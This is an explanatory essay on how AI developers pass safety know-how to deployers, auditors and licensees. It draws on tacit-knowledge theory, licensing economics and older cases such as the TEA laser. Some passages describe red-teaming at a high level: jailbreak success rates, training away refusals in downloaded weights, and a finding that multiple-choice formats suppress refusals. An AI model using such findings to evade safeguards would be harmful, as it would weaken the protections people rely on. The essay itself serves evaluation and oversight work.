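# Passing safety know-how from AI developers to deployers, auditors and licensees

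## What outside parties need to know, and the ways of telling them

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is software that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, so nobody can find out what it will do by reading its code. Its developers find out by testing it, watching it in use and fixing what goes wrong. They build up safety know-how this way, which is what someone must know or be able to do to run, test or judge the model safely. Other organisations build the model into their products or have to decide whether it is safe enough, and most of them took no part in that work. Older industries have a similar problem when one firm licenses a manufacturing process to another, and they usually call the handover technology transfer.

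### Who knows, and who needs to

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and builds its safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and rules that keep the model from causing harm or helping others cause it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on the leading AI companies, also counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends an existing model's abilities, for instance by training it further.

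A deployer uses the model in its own work or products. Often the model runs on the developer's machines and the deployer reaches it over the internet, so the developer's filters and monitoring can stay in place. The deployer has to pick tasks that suit the model, notice when it fails, and know what to do when a failure hurts somebody.

A licensee is a deployer that runs or modifies the model itself. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced, becomes a licensee. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers now layer their safeguards. They add some during training and others at deployment, then monitor the model after release, so that one layer may catch what another misses. Downloaded weights include only the safeguards added during training,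 so licensees have more to do than other deployers. They must build or find the other layers, and avoid damaging the trained safeguards when they modify the model.

An auditor is an outside person or body that checks a developer's model, safeguards or safety claims. Auditors include government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An auditor has to push a model to the limit of its abilities and then judge whether the results support the developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues cite cases where AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems before a model's release and the developers then dealt with them.

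European law uses slightly different terms. Under the AI Act's definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists together, a "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that sells a chatbot under its own brand can therefore legally be its provider, even though it did not train the underlying model and depends on the developer like any other deployer.

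### Facts, procedures and judgement

Some safety know-how consists of facts about a model, namely its known failures and test results. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a typical example, which is that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards of late-2025 models about half the time. That finding fits in one sentence, and a reader can use it without having attacked a model. The figure depends on who the attackers were and what counted as getting past the safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test. But those conditions are also facts that a developer could write down.

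Other know-how consists of procedures, such as setting up a filter or responding to an incident. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, matters most to auditors because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A tester may give the model a command line, keep the best of several answers, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. According to research cited in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

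AISI has turned part of this work into a checklist. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against test material leaking into the training data, fix obvious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might raise the score. But AISI also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and it treats the more intuitive and creative parts as evolving norms that its own community of practice shapes as it goes.

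Judgement is the ability to decide how to interpret a particular case. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a dangerous pathogen and gets nothing useful back. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and be refusing. If it is refusing, its safety depends on that refusal, which someone with the weights may be able to train away. A flat "I can't help with that" is easy to classify, but a vague and slightly wrong answer is much harder.

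The form of the question can also mislead the tester. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and reports that when the answer options were removed, a model refused many questions it had previously answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the paper traces the effect to components that commit the model to an answer letter quickly, without the build-up of internal signals that precedes a refusal in free text. Removing those components began to restore refusals. A tester who used only the multiple-choice version might conclude that the model's refusals do not work, while one who used only open questions might wrongly take the refusals to mean that the model knew nothing. A testing handbook can now warn about this effect, but it cannot convey the suspicion a good tester feels when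 a format nobody has studied produces odd results.

Deciding whether a flagged conversation matters is harder, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had to address this problem publicly. Its software flags conversations that may involve violence, and trained reviewers read them in context because the software can detect a signal but miss the intent. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never mention a target, a means or a time.

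In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent content and considered alerting the Canadian police. It found no credible or imminent planning and did not alert them, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The following February the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees had discussed the case before management decided against a referral. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on the Journal's reporting, adds that some of them saw the chats as a sign of real violence and wanted to call the police. It also describes a meeting where investigators, lawyers and product staff reviewed about ten cases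 to settle the criteria for referrals. The investigators wanted far more referrals than the 15 to 30 a year the company was then making, while the lawyers gave more weight to users' privacy.

Part of the disagreement was about how to weigh privacy against safety, which is not a matter of hidden skill, because managers can decide it and write the decision down. OpenAI does seem to have changed its threshold. It now says it would refer the same account, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the new total but notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Even after managers set a threshold, someone still has to judge whether a particular conversation is fiction, venting or rehearsal. OpenAI's staff worked on that by going through cases together. A deployer with its own chat service can read the published phrase about imminent and credible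 risk but doesn't have any of the ten cases.

### Four channels, cheapest first

Documents are the easiest way to pass on safety know-how, because once a developer has written one, more people can read it with no extra work. The usual document is a model card or system card, which the developer publishes to describe a model's uses, test results, limits and safeguards.

Tools and data are another way to pass on safety know-how. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of software that detects child sexual abuse material, along with practical resources for developers. In June, AISI had made public parts of the software behind its own evaluations. A good tool lets a company do some of what the tool's makers can do while knowing much less, but the company still has to decide what score counts as a hit and how to respond to one.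 A forum post, *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, goes further and argues that evaluation and monitoring depend on each organisation's circumstances, so developers cannot build much of either in isolation and ship it. The post offers no measurements, and its argument is more convincing for, say, a bank that wants to catch misuse of its own assistant than for a detector of images that are illegal everywhere.

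Technical assistance is help from the developer's staff beyond documents, such as answers to questions, training and joint troubleshooting. It lets recipients ask about their own cases, which the writer of a model card could not have foreseen. Helping one recipient takes staff time that cannot go to others.

On-site support is technical assistance from people who work on the other party's premises or inside its systems. A developer can send engineers to a customer, or auditors can work at the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second arrangement. Auditors on site can examine the developer's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, and check each source against the others. However, the developer has to vet the auditors, give them supervised rooms and company devices, and take engineers, security staff, lawyers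 and managers away from other work. It also risks a visitor leaving with trade secrets. In the first such assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, one person from METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026.

These methods are ordered by how much work it takes to reach one more recipient. A good detector may take far more work to build than a telephone call, but sharing it with a thousandth user takes almost none, while the thousandth call takes as long as the first. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who its licensees are, so most of them will never get more than documents and tools.

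### Codified, tacit and withheld knowledge

Codified knowledge has been set down in text, code or data that another person can use. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. Most people, for example, can recognise a face without being able to explain how. Charnock and colleagues give examples from inside an AI company: how engineers approach a security problem, how they get better performance out of an AI agent, and what they understand about the weak points of existing systems.

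Withheld knowledge is knowledge that people could write down and share, and often have written down, but keep back for commercial, legal or security reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already hold back details of how they think someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, because publishing those details could help someone trying to make them.

Staff also leave a great deal unwritten simply because writing takes time, or because it never occurs to them that an outsider would not know it. This knowledge is tacit by the definition above, though someone might be able to write it down in an afternoon.

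An outsider reading a model card cannot tell a detail the developer withheld from a skill that nobody can put into words, because both are absent from the text. The two gaps need very different remedies. A developer can send a withheld detail through the simplest channel as soon as it chooses to, under a confidentiality agreement if need be. Willingness to disclose does not help with the skill, because there is no text to disclose.

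This makes the successes of on-site work hard to interpret. When auditors on the premises find something that auditors working from documents missed, they may have learned a skill from the people around them, or they may only have seen papers and systems that the developer would not let out of the building. Charnock and colleagues name deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit of embedded assessments, and that access mostly solves the problem of developers withholding information.

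### An invented example

The following company does not exist. A chain of pharmacies downloads an open-weight model to answer customers' questions about medicines. The model card is complete, in the sense that the developer has put into it everything it could put into words and kept nothing back (real releases fall well short of this). On the first day, the chain's staff know:

- which uses the developer tested, and which it advises against;
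- how the model scored on safety tests, and under what conditions;
- the known failures, including a tendency to get children's doses wrong;
- which filters the developer runs in its own service, and at what settings;
- the steps the developer recommends after an incident.

The pharmacy cannot yet set the filter. The developer chose its settings for general conversation, where a question about overdoses is rare and worrying. Pharmacy customers often ask about overdoses, mostly because they have lost count of their tablets or found a child with the bottle. The recommended setting blocks these people, and a looser one may let through somebody who means harm. Someone has to read a few hundred real conversations to find a workable level. The developer does not know that level either, because the conversations had not happened when it wrote the card. An engineer who had tuned filters for other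 customers would probably find it sooner.

Outside parties also cannot tell whether their own changes have damaged the model. The chain trains the model further on its product leaflets and repeats the safety tests from the card. The model now gives a short, vague reply to a question about dangerous drug combinations. It may be refusing, it may not know the answer, or it may have picked up the style of the leaflets. The card has the old scores for comparison, but nobody on the staff has seen enough replies like this to tell which explanation is right.

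On the first evening, the monitoring software flags a customer. According to the card, staff should escalate when a person seems to be at risk, but the employee on duty has no earlier cases to compare this one with. A pharmacist down the corridor might judge it better than anyone at the developer could, so the developer doesn't have all of the missing know-how. The employee also has no number to call, and nobody has rehearsed the list of steps for an incident.

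More pages in the model card would not close these gaps, because the card was already complete. A better tool might close part of the first gap. An hour on the telephone with the developer might deal with the vague reply, and a few weeks beside an experienced reviewer might help with the flagged customer. The staff might also learn to handle all of this unaided by the end of the month. An invented case cannot show which of these would happen. The most useful evidence on which kind of know-how needs which channel comes from cases where two groups received the same know-how in different ways, with nothing kept secret from either, and somebody then checked what they could do.

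## Why some know-how is hard to write down

The theory of tacit knowledge starts from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi's observation in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His examples are mostly ordinary skills. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) remarks that he knows how to ride a bicycle and how to swim but cannot say how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. Swimmers do follow a rule, though most of them have probably never noticed it. Eric von Hippel (1994) points out in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* that they never quite empty their lungs when they breathe out.

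According to Polanyi, some know-how is hard to write down because people can describe what they are attending to, but are unsure, or quite ignorant, of what they rely on while doing so. Chris Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* retells Polanyi's example of a carpenter, who watches the nail and is aware of the hammer only as something that guides the hand. Similarly, a tester reading a model's answers may be attending to whether the model has an ability it isn't showing, while relying on small oddities of wording to decide. If a colleague asks how she could tell, she can name a few of these oddities, but perhaps not the ones that mattered.

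Polanyi wrote that if nobody can specify an art in detail, people can pass it on "only by example from master to apprentice". He also thought that words, formulae and maps mean nothing until a reader brings tacit knowledge to them. His argument must hold for some know-how much more than for the rest. If it held fully for everything, a system card would be close to worthless outside the company that wrote it, which is too pessimistic for plain facts such as test results.

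### Secrets, bodies and communities

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, complains that Polanyi tends to mystify the subject, and divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", such as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle, and Collins thinks people could in principle spell this out too. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though Collins allows that a genius may yet find a way.

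His example of collective knowledge is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard is social. Somatic knowledge hardly matters for AI safety, where most of the work happens at a keyboard. Collective knowledge matters a good deal, because the work also involves judgements that depend on social standards, such as how much caution is too much in an answer about medicines, or when a joke becomes a threat.

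Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person learning them. Until somebody writes relational knowledge down, a newcomer can get it, like the other kinds, only by dealing with people who have it. Auditors who have worked on site therefore can't tell from the experience alone which kind they picked up. Collins says that all his own earlier writing on the subject mixed up the three kinds.

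### Five reasons why a written account falls short

Of those earlier papers, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) is still the more practical guide. Collins asked why Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement, and listed five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on in person when written instructions have failed. The AI examples below are illustrations and do not come from Collins.

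Concealed knowledge is what a writer leaves out on purpose or for lack of space. For example, a developer may know which phrasings still get past its filter but publish only a success rate. Collins finds this kind philosophically uninteresting. The other four kinds occur even when the writer has unlimited space and nothing to hide.

Mismatched salience arises because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, and the writer and the reader attend to different ones. As a result, the writer doesn't realise what the reader needs to be told, and the reader doesn't know what to ask. Von Hippel quotes one of Collins's interviewees, who said that a copy of a gravity-wave detector might fail because the builder forgot to mention that a technician always sets a copy of *Physical Review* on the glued parts as a weight. In AI testing, the forgotten detail might be a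 time limit. The developer's staff might all give the model two hours for each task, because it used to run out of time at thirty minutes, and never write this down because it is routine to them. An auditor who keeps the default limit would then get a low score and could spend a week rewriting the prompts instead of raising the limit.

Ostensive knowledge is what someone can show another person but cannot convey in words, diagrams or photographs. An experienced reviewer might go through transcripts with a new colleague and point out which vague answers are refusals and which come from ignorance. AI testers have an advantage over Collins's physicists, who had to judge by eye how much grease to leave on a thread. A model's answers are text, so a developer can put five hundred of them in a file with a label on each. The file gives readers much of what a reviewer would point out in person, although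 they can't ask it why a particular answer got its label.

Knowledge is unrecognised when an expert does something important without knowing that it matters. A visitor can pick up the habit without either of them noticing. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), a working-paper version of the same study, mentions the varnish on Stradivari's violins, which his apprentices learned to use long before anyone understood its importance. Testers who always asked about hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice form may likewise not have known that the format mattered until researchers found that it suppresses refusals.

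Uncognised knowledge covers things people do without knowing how, such as speaking grammatically in their own language. Collins leaves open whether science will one day explain these abilities. People learn them by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. A moderator who grew up with a city's slang can tell when an apparent threat is banter between friends, but she couldn't write out the rules. Through her, the deployer has know-how that a developer on another continent lacks.

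Some of these difficulties ease with time. Collins describes four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. People meet and discover what one of them had taken for granted. Researchers learn why a habit matters and can then explain it in print. A skill that nobody can explain may spread until most of the field has it. Or someone packages the procedure as a "turnkey" method that people can use without the skill, which is roughly what AISI attempts when it releases evaluation software.

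He also suggests that documents report how hard the work was, which takes little effort. In his sample wording, a physicist might write that the first success took some 17 months and around 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. A reader who has failed five times then knows whether to worry. The same habit would help with elicitation. If an auditor fails to get a dangerous answer out of a model in three days, the significance of that failure depends greatly on whether the developer's own testers needed two hours or six weeks. The developer could report this in one line of a system card.

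### What the reader brings

Von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, focuses less on what people can put into words than on how hard information is to move. He calls information "sticky" to the extent that it takes extra money or effort to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Information can be sticky because it involves tacit skill, because there is a lot of it, because the recipient lacks the right background, or because its owner charges for access. He groups these causes together because he wants to predict where people will solve problems, whatever makes the information sticky. The grouping is less helpful for choosing a remedy, since withheld knowledge and tacit skill need different remedies.

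A large number of facts can be hard to pass on even when each one would be easy to send. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. None of the facts that explained a breakdown was very hard to move from the factory to the designers' laboratory, but nobody could tell which facts those were without working on the problem in the factory. Engineers drove between the two sites, which were two to three hours apart, and the work moved from one to the other about twice per breakdown on average and up to seven times. A developer diagnosing a failure at a customer's firm has the same difficulty, because the customer could send any log but neither of them knows which one is needed.

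Part of the difficulty lies with the reader, whose ability to learn from outside technical information is called absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990), whom von Hippel quotes, argue that a firm's ability to do this is "largely a function of the firm's prior related knowledge". That knowledge includes basic skills, a shared language, and what the firm has learned from its own research, manufacturing and marketing. Von Hippel gives the example of artists who want to make pictures from fractals and receive a program designed for mathematicians. Either someone must adapt the program for artists, or the artists must learn more mathematics. He also cites work on farming which found that people borrow little knowledge from elsewhere unless they do some research of their own.

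On this account, how much a document conveys depends on who reads it. Suppose a system card reports that a filter caught 95 per cent of attacks in the developer's test. A company with its own security testers will ask which attacks were tested and rerun some of them, while a shopkeeper may conclude that the filter is nearly perfect. Both can download the same open-weight model, so the developer will struggle to write one page that serves them equally well. The farming result also suggests that a deployer who does some testing will learn more from the developer's next document, even if the tests find nothing.

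### The economists' objection

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down, but hasn't been because it isn't worth the expense. In a passage that Kimble quotes, they complain that the term has become "unproductively amorphous" and now obscures more than it clarifies. Kimble notes that writers use it both for knowledge that is impossible to state and for knowledge that people can state with some difficulty.

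If know-how goes unwritten because of the cost of writing it down, people should write more down as that cost falls or the number of readers grows. There is some evidence that they do. OpenMind's survey of technology markets, *Innovation Inside and Outside the Company*, reports an argument from the economists Ashish Arora and Alfonso Gambardella that computers and a stronger scientific basis were shrinking the part of industrial technology that nobody could articulate. On their account, engineers could now define many design problems mathematically and capture them in software. AISI's elicitation protocol is also consistent with this, since testers who call their work partly a craft have put a good deal of it into a checklist.

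Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that Cowan and colleagues fail to separate know-what, meaning knowledge about the world, from know-how, meaning skill and competence. Codifying knowledge can lose some of it, and Johnson and colleagues deny that codifying is always progress. For example, an auditor with a checklist may check only what is on it. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, objects to the sharp division between tacit and codified knowledge. He uses John Searle's philosophy and recent biology to give Polanyi's loose idea of tacit knowledge a firmer basis.

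Another reply, which Kimble takes from Duguid (2005), is that a reader who doesn't know how to interpret a text needs a second text, or codebook, to explain it. The codebook needs interpreting too, so either it explains itself or the explanations never end. OpenAI, for example, could define "imminent" in its rule for alerting the police, then add sample cases and notes on how to compare a new case with them, but a reviewer would still have to make the comparison.

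A document can still work despite Duguid's regress, because readers in the same trade already share most of the codebook. The economists' assumption that know-how can be written down is therefore the better default for facts and procedures. If a developer's documents leave these out, the reason is more likely to be cost, forgetfulness or secrecy than that they can't be written down. The economists' case is weaker for judgement, because each new page of guidance raises new questions about how to apply it.

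### A break-even rule

Where cost does decide whether know-how is written down, writing is more worthwhile the more often the know-how will be used. Von Hippel considers a manufacturer that expects customers to use the same piece of its information *n* times, while each customer's own information is useful only once. The manufacturer then has *n* times as much reason as a customer to make its information easy to transfer. Chip makers acted on this incentive when they put their knowledge of the production process into design software, so that customers, who knew best what they needed a chip to do, could design their own circuits.

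Let *F* be the cost of writing some know-how down and *n* the number of recipients. Let *a* be the cost of helping one recipient in person without a document, and *d* the cost of the help that a recipient still needs after reading one. Helping everyone in person costs *na*. Writing first costs *F* + *nd*. Writing is therefore cheaper when

*F* < *n*(*a* − *d*).

The bracket is the saving per reader. Dividing *F* by it gives the number of recipients at which the two methods cost the same.

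In a hypothetical example, a developer's staff spend 400 hours writing a guide to testing a model. They spend 30 hours helping a recipient without the guide and 10 hours helping one who has read it, so each reader saves the developer 20 hours.

| Recipients | Hours, help in person only | Hours, guide plus remaining help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 420 |
| 20 | 600 | 600 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 10,000,400 |

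When only two auditors need the know-how, the developer meets with them because writing a guide would cost seven times as much. So a developer that offers a call when an auditor asks for full documentation isn't necessarily hiding something.

For a million people who download a model, the rule overwhelmingly favours writing, but no developer will supply the ten million hours in the bottom row, which is a year's work for nearly 6,000 people. It will spend its 400 hours, publish the guide and not provide the remaining help. The downloaders then have to work out whatever they couldn't learn from the guide, or do without it.

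The rule also covers both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. In Polanyi's case, a skill can't be written down at all, so readers need as much help as everyone else. Then *d* equals *a*, the saving is zero, and no number of readers justifies the document. Cowan and colleagues have in mind knowledge for which the saving is real but *F* is too high or *n* too low. Absorptive capacity affects *d*. The guide is worth writing for as few as 15 readers if they are experts who need only two more hours of help each, but if they are novices who still need 25 hours, it has to reach more than 80.

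A new model version can make a guide obsolete before it has saved as much time as it took to write. Suppose a guide takes 400 hours to write and, with five new customers arriving each month, saves the developer 100 hours a month. If the developer replaces the model after three months and the guide becomes useless, the developer has lost 100 hours. But if the model is replaced every three months, most of the guide still holds, and staff can revise it for each new version in 100 hours, then writing and revising it takes 700 hours in the first year and saves 1,200. When updates are frequent, it therefore makes more sense to write down methods that outlast a version and explain the current version's quirks by telephone. However, deployers often need to know about those quirks right after an update, and most people who download a model have nobody to telephone.

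The rule counts only the developer's hours. It leaves out any harm to a deployer's customers when know-how never reaches the deployer, so a developer that follows the rule will write down less than those customers would want. It also leaves out the risk that an attacker reads the guide, which is a reason to write less. Using an AI model to draft the guide would lower *F*, but mainly for things the staff already know they should mention.

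### Why a seller may skimp on know-how

*Licensing Tacit Knowledge* (Ashish Arora, 1995) does not assume that the party with the know-how, here the AI developer, wants the recipient to succeed. A firm that buys the right to use a patented technology usually needs the seller's know-how as well, which is costly to transfer and difficult to specify in a contract. According to OpenMind, nobody can objectively verify whether the seller provided it. A seller who has already been paid can therefore skimp on the help. If part of the payment depends on the help, the buyer has a reason to call it inadequate and withhold that part.

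Arora proposes spreading the payments over time and relying on the patent. The seller can't take back know-how once the buyer has learned it, but can still withdraw the right to use the technology, which makes the know-how worth less.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why this works. Helping the buyer costs the seller $100,000, and the buyer then owes a last instalment of $300,000. Keeping the licence is worth $500,000 to a buyer who has the know-how but only $200,000 to one who doesn't. If the seller skimps on the help, the buyer will let the licence lapse rather than pay $300,000, and the seller loses $300,000 to save $100,000. If the seller helps properly and the buyer refuses to pay, the buyer loses a licence worth $500,000 to save $300,000. Neither gains by cheating, and no court has to decide whether the help was good enough.

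The example depends on the licence being worth more to a buyer who has the know-how. Arora concludes that broader patents can improve the transfer even of unpatented know-how. Other things that a seller can withhold may have the same effect. *Contracting for tacit knowledge*, which uses Indian data, suggests that contracts for know-how can work better when sellers tie it to sales of other inputs.

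Hegde (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Structure of License Contracts*, examined 505 biomedical licences from 1995 to 2008. In 57 per cent of them, the buyer owed milestone payments or minimum royalties on top of an upfront fee and ordinary royalties. Royalty rates were higher where the inventor's tacit knowledge mattered more, which makes sense because a royalty pays the inventor only if the product sells, and so gives the inventor a reason to keep helping. Where the inventor could write the knowledge down, buyers preferred upfront fees or milestones. Inventors might also accept a high royalty because they privately expect the invention to succeed, and Hegde had to use indirect measures to separate the two explanations. Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby (2008), in *Inventor Moral Hazard in University Licensing*, identify consulting contracts as another way to keep an inventor involved.

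AI developers can copy these arrangements only where they have something to withdraw and a payment still to come. A deployer that reaches a model over the internet usually pays as it uses the model. It can leave if the help is poor, and the developer can cut off its access if it doesn't pay. Someone who downloads open weights has usually paid nothing and keeps a copy that the developer can't retrieve, so the developer has no later payment to earn by helping. With auditors, the developer may even have an incentive to withhold help, because an auditor who learns more about the model is likely to find more wrong with it.

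## What older technologies show about transfer

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and physicists in several countries set out to build their own. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the know-how reached Britain. The laser suited such a study because it was small and fairly cheap, and anyone could tell whether it worked. A physicist who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days.

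In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later interviewed people at five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Two people described trying to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

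The papers were often incomplete on purpose, so this is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it looks. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Physicists also held back in person. Some showed visitors only part of the apparatus, and others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works well because a beginner doesn't know what to ask. The study therefore can't show what a full and honest document would have achieved.

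Some of the missing know-how was unknown to the experts too. One laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. A physicist from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his earlier experience. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. One recipient found such electrodes impossible to make, but a second British laboratory filed them roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. One sentence saying that rough electrodes would work might have saved as much, but the laboratory that supplied the equations apparently didn't know that they would.

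By the time Collins wrote, a far more detailed article had come out, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory decided to follow it and first telephoned the writers to check that the tolerances were right. After the call, the laboratory switched from aluminium to graphite electrodes and decided to contract out the machining. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work. In terms of the break-even rule, the article may have made *d*, the help a reader still needs, fairly small but not zero.

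Helping in person took up a lot of the experts' time. One of the inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that demands for lectures and appearances halted his development programme for a year. The Canadian firms that bought licences received engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. The British laboratories relied mostly on people they already knew, and nearly every laboratory preferred to help those who had something to offer in return.

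### What visits added to the sapphire measurement

The sapphire case, which Collins studied later, involved a source willing to help. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could ring for an exceptionally long time. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q. The team reported values up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million.

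In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, but got a Q no higher than about 20 million. Checkhov then looked at the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. He returned with another one in 1999, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result from an American-grown crystal, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

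To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp lowers the reading. The Glasgow group learned from Checkhov to keep the thread very short and to use fine silk instead of steel piano wire. They also learned to do most runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each one. The group's leader said that the main lesson was patience. In the past, they would have been tempted to accept a figure if several runs in a morning agreed on it, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

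Some of this was already in print. A book by members of the Moscow team, published in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film such as pork fat where the thread touches the crystal, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. The Glasgow group had used a different grease and longer threads. Collins points out that a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic. The Glasgow group learned from the visits which details to take literally, but a more explicit book could have made some of this clear.

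The visits also persuaded the Glasgow group that the Russian result was real, months before they saw a high reading themselves. Their leader trusted Checkhov because his predictions about the apparatus kept coming true, and that trust survived the mix-up over the crystal. The trust was useful to people copying a difficult technique because it kept them trying. It would be a fault in an auditor, who is supposed to believe the developer's result only after checking it.

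Nobody compared the Glasgow group with one that had complete instructions but no visitor, so the study doesn't show which things the group needed to see and which it could have been told. It was also possible to succeed without a visit. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire.

### What transfer costs, and what gets in the way

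In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) studied 26 projects that moved manufacturing technology from one country to another. He measured the cost of transfer as the value of the resources used to complete it successfully. Transfer averaged 19 per cent of total project cost, ranging from 2 to 59 per cent, and tended to cost less when the supplier had transferred the same technology before. Experience probably lowers the cost of transfer in AI too, but the percentages don't carry over, because copying an AI product costs almost nothing and helping the recipient may make up most of the total cost.

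Hurrying a transfer also costs money. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on 20 international projects to estimate how much more a firm paid to finish a plant sooner. The cost rose more steeply with speed when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. A developer that wants customers to build on a new model within weeks of its release is in a similar position. Small suppliers may find hurrying hardest. In a review of the field, Eden, Levitas and Martinez conclude that producing and transferring technology costs small firms more than it costs multinationals, because of their size and poor financing.

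Even within one company, where patents and contracts hardly matter, good practices often fail to spread. To find out why, Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied 122 attempts to copy a practice from one unit to another at eight companies, including AT&T Paradyne, Chevron and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to costing methods. He received 271 completed questionnaires from the units that had the practices, the units that wanted them and third parties.

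The questionnaires covered nine possible barriers and five measures of trouble, such as delays, overspending and unexpected problems after the practice was in use. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which assigns weights to the barriers and troubles so that the weighted sum of the barriers correlates as closely as possible with the weighted sum of the troubles. The correlation was 0.87. A barrier with a larger weight contributes more to this correlation, other things being equal.

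| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Company gives little support to transfers | 0.10 |
| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is poor at keeping up new practices | −0.25 |

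In these figures, lack of motivation matters much less than what the recipient already knows, how well anyone understands the practice, and how easily the two units can talk. Managers, however, usually blame motivational problems such as jealousy, turf wars and a dislike of ideas from elsewhere. The negative weight in the last row would mean that units good at keeping up practices had more trouble. Szulanski suggests these units found it harder to drop their old routines.

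The ranking of the top three barriers is fairly reliable, but the ranking of the others is not. The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires because of missing answers. When Szulanski dropped one measure of trouble, he could use 142, and the same three barriers still ranked highest, but others changed places. The sample included few failed or abandoned transfers. The same people rated the barriers and the trouble, so someone who remembered a bad transfer may have rated the recipient lower because of it.

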